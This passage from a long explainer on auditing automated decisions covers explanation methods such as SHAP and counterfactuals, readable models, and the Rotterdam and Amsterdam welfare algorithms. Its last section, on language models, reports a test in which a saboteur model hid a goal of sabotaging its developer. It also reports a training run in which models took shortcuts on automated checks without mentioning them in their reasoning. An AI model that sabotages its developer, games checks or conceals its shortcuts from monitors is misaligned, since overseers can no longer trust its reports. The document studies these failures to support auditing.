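*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how methods handle correlated inputs and inputs that interact. For example, debt and postcode interact at the lender that deducts 12 points only from applicants with both high debt and a bad postcode. For someone with both, learning the postcode before the debt raises the expected deduction by 3 points, and learning it afterwards raises it by 6. One method might report the postcode's effect as 3 points and another as 6, while SHAP averages the two.

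*GRANITE* divides the data into groups within which these effects are as small as possible. If the auditor looks only at applicants with high debt, all three methods attribute 6 points to the bad postcode. This finding is more useful because it shows which applicants the postcode hurts.

Sarpong and Commey say that before reporting that two methods disagree, an analyst should confirm that both explain the same output, divide the inputs the same way, use the same comparison group, treat unknown inputs alike, and draw enough samples. They think most reported disagreements fail these conditions because the methods were calculating different things.

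*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement between explanation methods as a practical sign of robustness and disagreement as a sign of where to look more closely. Agreement is useful, but methods that share an assumption can be wrong in the same way. In our example, two methods that both compared the applicant with all applicants would agree that her income had helped her, and neither would show how far it fell below the incomes of people who got loans. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. The auditor should ask whether the lender did this, because agreement would then be weaker evidence.

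Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP throughout and found that models with matching predictions could still get different attributions. Two models can reach the same decision in different ways, so this needn't be a fault in SHAP. But it means the lender can't reliably explain its neural network by running SHAP on a simpler substitute, even if the two make the same decisions.

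### Asking what the explanation rules out

An explanation may be stable and correctly calculated and still give the reader no information beyond the decision itself. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose as a minimum standard that someone who reads an explanation should be able to rule out at least some ways the model might treat other people.

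Their framework starts with F, the set of all models that the auditor considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The auditor then learns the output of the lender's model f for an applicant x₀. This leaves the models that give her the same output:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

The explanation E leaves only those that would also get the same explanation:

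F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

The auditor then draws a random sample of other applicants and considers every pattern of outputs that each set of models could produce for them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that F_explain allows fewer patterns than F_predict. It is uninformative if both sets always allow the same patterns, however large the sample.

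An explanation may give the gradient, or slope, of the score for each input. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, the gradient gives all its weights and the applicant's score then gives the constant, which identifies the model exactly. But if the model may also have wiggles too small to affect any score noticeably, the gradient at the applicant's exact position may reflect a wiggle instead of the overall slope. The auditor can then no longer rule out any pattern of outputs for other people.

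The results for other methods have a similar cause. A flexible enough model can match one applicant's explanation and still give everyone else in the sample any output. Her SHAP values, for example, depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that match hers exactly on at least one input. If inputs such as income vary continuously, a deep decision tree can place each other person in the sample in their own tiny region of the input space that contains no such cases. It can then give those people any output without changing her SHAP values.

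The table lists the main results for models without a limit on their complexity, and the extra knowledge that makes each explanation informative.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope; all polynomials | The slope is limited and can change only gradually, or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
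| SHAP (interventional) | Decision trees of any depth; models that add up one such tree per input | The model is a single tree with a known limit on its depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | The tree has a known depth limit, or the anchor has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | The tree has a known depth limit, or there is a known limit on how fast the score can change and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
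| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes in the row above | It needs no extra limit |

Limiting a tree's depth helps because a tree with K levels of questions has at most 2ᴷ end points. A tree with three levels has at most eight, so it can't make a separate exception for each of hundreds of applicants.

The nearest counterfactual is informative because every application closer to the original must get the original decision. An ordinary counterfactual doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the lender tells an applicant it would have approved her with a debt of 1.5. A complicated model could approve her at 1.5 and reject her at 1.4, so she might pay off more than the lender suggested and still not get the loan. Most software searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so an auditor should treat the result as an ordinary one unless the provider can prove it is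 the nearest.

Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the same unrestricted classes, although the proof for anchors requires that the anchors don't overlap. This is a reason for caution about treating an average of thousands of SHAP values as a description of the whole model.

The theorem shows only that the explanations can't completely rule out any pattern of decisions. They might still make some patterns improbable. If the postcode index had large negative SHAP values for 5,000 applicants from one ethnic group, an auditor would have good reason to investigate the index, but would still need to run paired tests to prove its effect.

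An explanation can also pass this check and still reveal little about the model. Every real decision tree has a finite depth, and if the lender discloses that its tree has 15 levels, SHAP becomes informative by definition. But a tree of that depth can have 32,768 end points, so it could still treat a few hundred applicants in almost any way. The framework doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, and Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their results cover only tabular data, not text or language models.

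The auditor should ask the lender for known limits on the model, such as its maximum depth, and confirm them by inspecting the model. The auditor can then try to describe two models that both fit the decision, the explanation and these limits, but for which the answer to the audit question differs. If two such models exist, the explanation isn't enough to answer the question. A lender could avoid much of this difficulty by using a model that people can read directly.

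### Comparing the explanation with other decisions

Some explanations of an applicant's decision also imply how the model treats similar applicants, which an auditor can compare with the decisions those applicants received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg divide such an explanation into a local region around the applicant and a simple rule that should imitate the model within that region. For an anchor, the region contains everyone who meets the anchor's condition, and the rule gives them all the same decision. For a gradient, the region is a small ball around the applicant, and the rule is linear.

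The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

local loss = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]

Suppose the lender gives an applicant an anchor stating that the model rejects 95% of people with debt above 1 and a postcode index below −1. In the auditor's random sample of 10,000 past decisions, 200 concern people who meet this condition. If the model approved 30 of the 200, the estimated local loss is 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the 5% implied by the lender's anchor is very unlikely to be right.

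To assess all of the lender's explanations, the auditor sets a limit, such as a local loss of 10%, and estimates how many exceed it. A provider could stay below any limit by making the regions tiny. A region containing only the applicant has no local loss, but its explanation is worthless because it only repeats the decision about her.

The size of the regions also determines how many decisions the auditor needs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality as the smallest share of the population in any region. The number of decisions needed is roughly inversely proportional to locality, so halving locality about doubles the number. They prove that with too few decisions, the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also describe a method that works when the regions are reasonably large.

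The region an explanation covers shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an explanation restricts each input to a range that contains half of all applicants, and the inputs are independent. With three inputs, the region holds one eighth of applicants, so 10,000 decisions supply about 1,250 for comparison. With 20 inputs, it holds one applicant in 2²⁰ (about a million), so 10,000 decisions would almost certainly supply none. The auditor would need about 105 million decisions to expect 100 comparison cases. Correlated inputs would make some regions fuller, but an auditor can't count on this.

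The provider can't always solve the problem by enlarging the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one decision on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite on the middle one. For a point on the outer sphere, a ball-shaped region with a linear rule either has a local loss of at least one sixth or contains at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

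These results assume the auditor sees decisions and explanations only for people drawn at random. Rejected applicants who pooled their letters would be in roughly this position. An auditor who can query the model could instead submit hundreds of invented applications from inside the region. These applications would have to resemble real ones, and the lender would have to answer with the model it really uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model could overcome the problem. They still consider anchors auditable for tables with few inputs, which would include our lender's.

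SHAP doesn't fit this framework because it specifies neither a region nor a rule. If the lender tells an applicant that debt lowered her score by one point, it makes no claim about anyone else, so the auditor has nothing to compare with other decisions. The auditor can ask the lender to add such a claim, for example that debt lowers the score of every applicant with a similar income by 0.8 to 1.2 points, but can't run this check without one.

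### Considering the provider's interest

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model reasons fairly. They report that providers can make the explanations of a discriminatory model look harmless. For example, a lender accused of discrimination would rather attribute a decision to an applicant's debt than to her postcode.

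Some explanations from a provider are still stronger evidence than others. If the lender's explanation shows that the postcode index lowered an applicant's score, the auditor can take it fairly seriously, because the lender had no obvious reason to invent it. An explanation that attributes the low score only to debt deserves less weight, because honest and dishonest lenders might both give it.

The auditor can reduce the problem by choosing the explanation method, the comparison group and the cases before seeing any results, and by running the calculation on the archived model. If the lender insists on running the calculation, the auditor should at least repeat it for a random selection of cases. A signed record made at the time of the decision also helps, but it only protects against later changes.

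The other problems remain even without the provider's influence. Günther and colleagues' results hold even if the provider is honest and calculates every explanation exactly.

### Using explanations to explore and debug

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept these limits and still argue that an explanation only needs to suggest where to look. Günther and colleagues agree that explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks on a model.

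This defence works well when the auditor can test each suggestion. Without one, an auditor may have to run a full round of paired tests on every input of a thirty-input model. If SHAP ranks the postcode first, the auditor can start there. One round is enough if the ranking is right, and if it is wrong, the auditor has wasted one round and can go on to the next input.

An explanation is a less useful guide to testing when it misses a fault. If the fault involves the postcode but SHAP ranks that input twelfth, an auditor who tests only the top five won't find it. Auditors should therefore use explanations to decide what to test first, not what to leave out. Because rankings can vary considerably, it is also sensible to run SHAP several times with different comparison groups and test every input that ranks near the top in any run. The audit report should list any inputs that there wasn't time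 to test.

The defence also assumes that people follow up. The data scientists surveyed by Krishna and colleagues mostly resolved conflicts between explanations by arbitrary rules or not at all, which is a reason for audit plans to require a follow-up test. A rejected applicant usually can't run such a test, so an explanation that is good enough for a developer to use in debugging may not be good enough to put in a rejection letter.

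Auditors can also check whether an explanation method is good at finding faults. In a test that Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers replace a model's learned weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. The explanation should change substantially, since the model no longer contains anything it learned. Guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting the important parts of an image, failed this test. A method that fails is unsuitable even for exploration, although one that passes may still be unhelpful.

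A more demanding test is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the explanation reveals it. In Sarpong and Commey's version for text, researchers train a model on data containing a deliberate shortcut, verify that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation ranks the relevant words near the top. Our lender could train a copy of its model on data in which applications sent on Sundays usually fail, use paired tests to confirm that the copy penalises Sundays, and then check whether SHAP ranks the day of the week highly. A high ranking would support using SHAP to look for similar faults, but not different ones, such as a penalty that applies only to a rare combination of inputs.

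### What an auditor may write

An auditor who cites an attribution should give enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this, which includes the model and the exact output explained, how the analyst grouped the inputs, the comparison group, the treatment of unknown inputs, the number of samples, the variation between runs, the results of any tests, and the method's known weaknesses.

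The table gives suggested wording for each check, using invented results for our lender. Even if an explanation passes every check, the auditor still needs to test the model's decisions before writing that the model is fair or that changing an input would have changed the decision.

| Check | If the explanation passes | If it fails, or the auditor can't run the check |
|---|---|---|
| Different comparison groups | "Debt lowered the applicant's score most, whether compared with all applicants or with approved ones." | "Debt was the main reason compared with all applicants, and income was the main reason compared with approved ones." |
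| Repeated runs | "Debt ranked first in all 20 runs and in a calculation with the full data." | "The leading reason changed between runs, so this report does not name a main reason." |
| Different methods with matching settings | "Three methods with the same settings ranked debt first." | "The methods disagreed about applicants with high debt, whom the auditor then tested separately." |
| What the explanation rules out | "This is the nearest counterfactual, so every application closer to the original gets the same decision." | "The explanation describes this applicant's case and supports no firm conclusion about how the model treats others." |
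| Comparison with other decisions | "The stated rule matched 97% of the 1,250 past decisions in its region." | "The rule was wrong in 15% of 200 cases, against the lender's figure of 5%." Or: "No other decision fell within the region, so the auditor could not verify the rule." |
| The provider's interest | "The auditor chose the method and settings in advance and ran them on the archived model." | "The lender supplied this explanation, and the auditor could not reproduce it." |

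## Reading a simple model directly

An auditor can check the logic of a human-readable model without relying on a separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

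This argument works best against explanations that approximate a model with a simpler one. It applies less well to a nearest counterfactual, which can be entirely correct but leaves out most of the model.

An imitation can also predict a model's outputs well from inputs the model never uses. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American court data, so an imitation could use race to predict the scores of a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores, which predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, which ProPublica reached by counting the score's wrong predictions.

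Rudin argues that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on tables of data with meaningful columns. For such data, she calls the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth, though many people accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. Her main example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

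A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Being able to read a model can help developers make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing them improved the predictions significantly.

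Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law should ban a black box if a readable model performs as well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are. An auditor can ask our lender for this comparison even without such a law.

### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's evidence comes largely from examples. She has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she accepts that some may exist. COMPAS is also an unusual model to compare against, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin believes that people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against keeping models secret than against making them complex.

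Readable models can also be difficult to build, because they require experts who know the subject and finding the best simple model can be computationally hard. Rudin replies that in high-stakes settings a flawed model is worse than the extra work. She has no similar answer to the commercial objection that few customers would pay for three rules they could copy, and thinks only policy can solve that problem.

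Some companies argue that people would game a model they could read. Rudin answers that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, as when a borrower raises her credit score by paying off debt. This argument is less convincing for fraud detection, where a dishonest applicant who knew which details attracted attention could change only what she wrote on the form.

The most recent reply, Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), concerns language models. Leonelli shares Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations but argues that many institutions no longer have the choice she describes, because a decision tree can't replace a language model. Leonelli would have the language model extract facts from documents and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities. In a benefits case, experts would specify in advance how employment, income and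 residency affect eligibility, and the network would infer eligibility from the extracted facts. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody can yet translate reliably between the language model and the network. Our lender scores people on three numbers, so it can still choose a readable model.

### One curve per input

An additive model gives each input its own curve, reads one number off each curve, and adds the numbers up:

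score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ is the first input and f₁ is its curve. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. An explainable boosting machine, a method from Microsoft Research, learns the shape of each curve from data. For example, in a lender's model, the curve for income might rise steeply and then flatten, because extra income matters less for applicants who can already afford the loan.

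The software starts with flat curves. It builds a small decision tree from one input alone and uses the tree to slightly reduce the model's remaining errors. It then does the same for the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Adding up all the trees for one input gives a single curve with many small steps.

The software described by the OECD also searches for pairs of inputs that interact, and the model can include a few of these pairs as extra terms. An auditor can view each pair as a coloured grid, with one input on each axis. For a yes-or-no prediction, a fixed formula turns the total into a probability.

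The spring version of our lender's model has this additive form. It calculated the applicant's score by adding the points for each input, so those points explain the score faithfully.

### What an auditor can check on the curves

Suppose the lender's postcode curve is 0 for average and better areas and falls to −45 in the worst. The auditor can conclude that the postcode never lowers anyone's score by more than 45 points. The cut-off is 600, so applicants whose other points total at least 645 would pass even in the worst area, and those with less than 600 would fail even in the best. The postcode can't have decided either group's cases. Our applicant had 625 points before the 45-point deduction for her postcode index, so it did decide hers. SHAP values for thousands of applicants couldn't guarantee such a limit for people outside the sample.

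The auditor can also check that more debt never raises a score, or look for sudden drops that the lender can't justify. If the model has no interaction terms, the auditor can rule out a hidden penalty for any combination of inputs, such as high debt and a bad postcode. With a black box, the auditor would have to search for such penalties by testing.

These conclusions hold only for the model the auditor has read, so the auditor still needs to reproduce logged scores to confirm that the lender used that model. The curves also show each input's effect in the model, which may differ from its effect in the world. If income and postcode are closely related, training could assign some of one's effect to the other with almost no change to most predictions.

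A model with no curve for ethnicity may still treat ethnic groups differently, since the postcode can stand in for ethnicity. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) recommends readable models, but it also tells developers to record which protected traits each input might reveal and what justifies using that input. Answering those questions requires knowledge of the city and its people.

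### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year, the city referred about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people for investigation. The model took 315 inputs, including age, gender, language and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and added up the results of 500 decision trees, so it was not readable in Rudin's sense.

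The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports investigated it with the magazine WIRED. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the material. Rotterdam gave them the source code, the list of inputs, internal evaluations and finally the model file. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, then accidentally included the data in the code of a web page of charts.

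The journalists tested each input in two ways. First they compared the scores of real groups, such as the men and women in the training data. Then they ran a paired test, in which they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both.

Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the journalists changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so women's other characteristics had been offsetting part of the effect of gender. Parents' share of the high-risk group in the real data was almost 1.7 times their share of the population. When the journalists gave everyone one child, that factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents shared.

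Language had a larger effect. The model was 2.22 times as likely to flag people when the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor rather than good. It was more than five times as likely to flag people with the profile of a migrant mother as those with the profile of a single Dutch man.

Changing one input sometimes produced impossible profiles, such as non-parents with two children. The journalists found more than 130 rules linking inputs and changed linked inputs together. Some odd combinations may have remained, such as people over 60 with very young children. They repeated the tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results.

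An outsider could have shown little of this. According to a story by the same journalists, republished by the Pulitzer Center, auditors had found in 2021 that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. A list of the people flagged might have revealed gaps between groups, but not how much of each gap came from gender or parenthood alone. However, the journalists compared groups by running the model on altered data, which they could have done without reading the trees, through an interface that accepted unlimited queries.

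They learned things from the code and training data that they could not have learned from queries. The code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, and Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Despite having so few young examples, the model relied on age more than any other input and gave younger people higher scores.

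The journalists could not establish whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations, so the journalists knew that women got higher scores but not whether women broke the rules more often. Even those results might have misled them, because the city had chosen whom to investigate based on tips and targeted campaigns.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had already stopped using the model in 2021, after changing which inputs it used four times. But it disputes how serious a referral was. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council, describes the re-examinations as routine interviews that mostly corrected errors, not fraud investigations. Braun and colleagues report that some referrals led to home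 visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

### Hundreds of simple inputs

Anyone can follow one of Rotterdam's trees, which has at most nine questions to answer, but following all 500 could involve 4,500 questions. An additive model would be easier to read, but with 315 inputs it would still have 315 curves, plus 49,455 possible pairwise interaction terms to consider.

A reader who examines the inputs one at a time can miss their combined effect. About 20 of Rotterdam's inputs measured language, and together they had a larger effect than the most influential one. Other inputs carried the same information less obviously. Some records of meetings with the city showed whether someone had passed the Dutch language requirement. Caseworkers were less likely to write comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and the missing comments slightly raised the score of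 the journalists' invented migrant worker.

In an additive model without interaction terms, an auditor can add up the curves for all the language inputs to get their exact combined effect. Knowing which inputs belong together is harder, because no curve shows that a missing comment partly reflects how well someone knows Dutch. Rudin favours models with few inputs because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so they can't see how hundreds work jointly.

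More inputs also create more chances for mistakes. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. At that rate, if errors are independent, 14% of records with 15 inputs would contain at least one error, compared with 96% of records with 315 inputs.

### Amsterdam's readable alternative

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

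Critics could argue about the design in detail. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. The council still opposed the project because it considered the algorithm disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Changing the curves could not have resolved that objection.

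The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems that nobody could see in the curves. First, caseworkers had labelled the cases partly on subjective judgement, so the model could learn their prejudices. Second, they had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas they normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The first model was biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

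| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share it flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Dutch applicants fare better on the first three measures and non-Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly.

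It couldn't have equalised all four measures with an imperfect model. Judging by the figures, about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled "worth investigating". Suppose a model flagged 40% of each group and was wrong about a quarter of the people it flagged. It would then wrongly flag 10% of each group, so three of the measures would be equal. But 53% of Dutch applicants and only 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so the third measure, the share of those people who were wrongly flagged, would be 19% for Dutch applicants and 25% for non-Dutch ones.

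The law doesn't clearly settle which measure to use. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how closely such measures match the legal test for discrimination.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among the other cases. Before this change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants, and afterwards the rates were almost equal. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

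### Why Amsterdam dropped Smart Check

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding cases worth investigating. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The first model had been biased against non-Dutch applicants and men.

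Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because the city had set the cut-off too low, a problem it could easily have fixed. Half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but far fewer of the real applications were. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 22% of 800 women and 18% of 800 men, the gap would have been four percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points.

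The curves show how the model turns an application into a score, but not who will apply next month or whether an investigator will find a problem. To measure the bias, the journalists needed results for real applicants, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

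The project manager wanted about another year to refine the model. But the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. *Researchworthiness*, the public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, lists the system as out of use. The city updated the entry in September 2025, but it still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do.

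Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected before the pilot that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. He also thought it was wrong to judge people by data about others' past behaviour, no matter how readable the model was.

After the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Its own comparison had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and their judgement can't be inspected directly, as the model's 15 curves can. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

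## Examining the inside of a language model

If our lender replaced its credit model with a chatbot, an auditor would have no curves to read, only billions of numbers. The chatbot would take in an application letter, bank statements and pages of instructions, and produce several paragraphs. To find out why it wrote them, an auditor could read the reasoning it wrote before answering, study its activations, or edit the prompt and measure how the output changes.

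### Why a list of features isn't enough

Attributions such as SHAP values divide one number among inputs with fixed meanings. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token's meaning depends on its neighbours. For example, "low" helps a loan applicant in "low debt" but hurts her in "low income". A list of scores for 3,000 tokens would be very hard to interpret. It is also unclear what the scores should explain. An analyst can attribute the probability of one word to the input tokens, but the auditor may want to know why the chatbot's letter gave the applicant's neighbourhood as a reason, which the chatbot could have worded in many ways.

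Words also act together. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied a mistake by Gemma, an open model from Google. A user had asked Gemma to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than max, then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The researchers renamed the two inputs, left the rest of the program alone, and counted the mistakes again:

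| Names of the two inputs | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

If SHAP compared each original name with a neutral one, it would split the error between the two original names, as it split the 12-point deduction between high debt and a bad postcode. It would assign about 37 percentage points to "max" and 47 to "min", although changing either name alone removes at least 70 of the 84 points.

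The list of token scores also wouldn't show why Gemma makes the mistake. Gemma still made it 57% of the time when the inputs were called "upper" and "lower", so the cause seems to be names that suggest limits, which an auditor could explain in a sentence but not with a score for each token.

### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is convenient evidence because anyone can read it, and it is sometimes incriminating. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test in which an auditor had to find three saboteurs among five models. One saboteur refused an improper request, which looked like good behaviour, but its written reasoning included a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and a discussion of whether refusing would win it more trust.

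Written reasoning can also leave out the real cause of an answer. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A chatbot would have the same fault if it favoured the first loan application in a file but wrote about the applicants' finances in its reasoning.

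In another case, the user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When the researchers gave the character a fictional name, the peace-seeking version appeared in only 3 of 30 responses, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had probably overridden the request. The reasoning in the Wilson responses wasn't false, but in 27 of the 30 it contained nothing about how to portray him, so nobody could have predicted the portrayal from it.

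Training can make written reasoning less informative. Models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as satisfying an automated check without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

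An auditor who counted admissions would have thought that training had removed most of the problem, when the problem had grown. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. They still give auditors a reason to ask whether a developer has ever trained a model based on what its reasoning contains, even by accident.

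The written reasoning of the most capable models is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. When Anthropic investigates harmful behaviour, it treats this reasoning cautiously and also looks at what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. Anthropic wants to establish whether the model noticed the harm, because a model that fails to notice needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead.

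If a model's reasoning describes taking a shortcut, an auditor can therefore treat that as a strong lead and check it against what the model did. Reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut is much weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. In Google's run, an auditor reading the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end.

### Putting activations into words

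An auditor with white-box access can also study the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks such a list down into a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An auditor then gets labels such as "chocolate in recipes", but only for concepts the autoencoder happened to learn.

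In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token and describes them in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt numbers:

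loss = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

Here h is the list of activations for one token, z is the verbaliser's description of h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's reconstruction of h from z. The double bars and the square give the squared distance between h and R(z), and E means the average over many tokens. The reconstructor learns to get closer to h from a given description, while the verbaliser learns to write descriptions that make this easier.

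The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

The term h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a description of at most a few hundred words preserves much of what distinguishes one activation from another. The score doesn't mean that 60% to 80% of the description's sentences are true.

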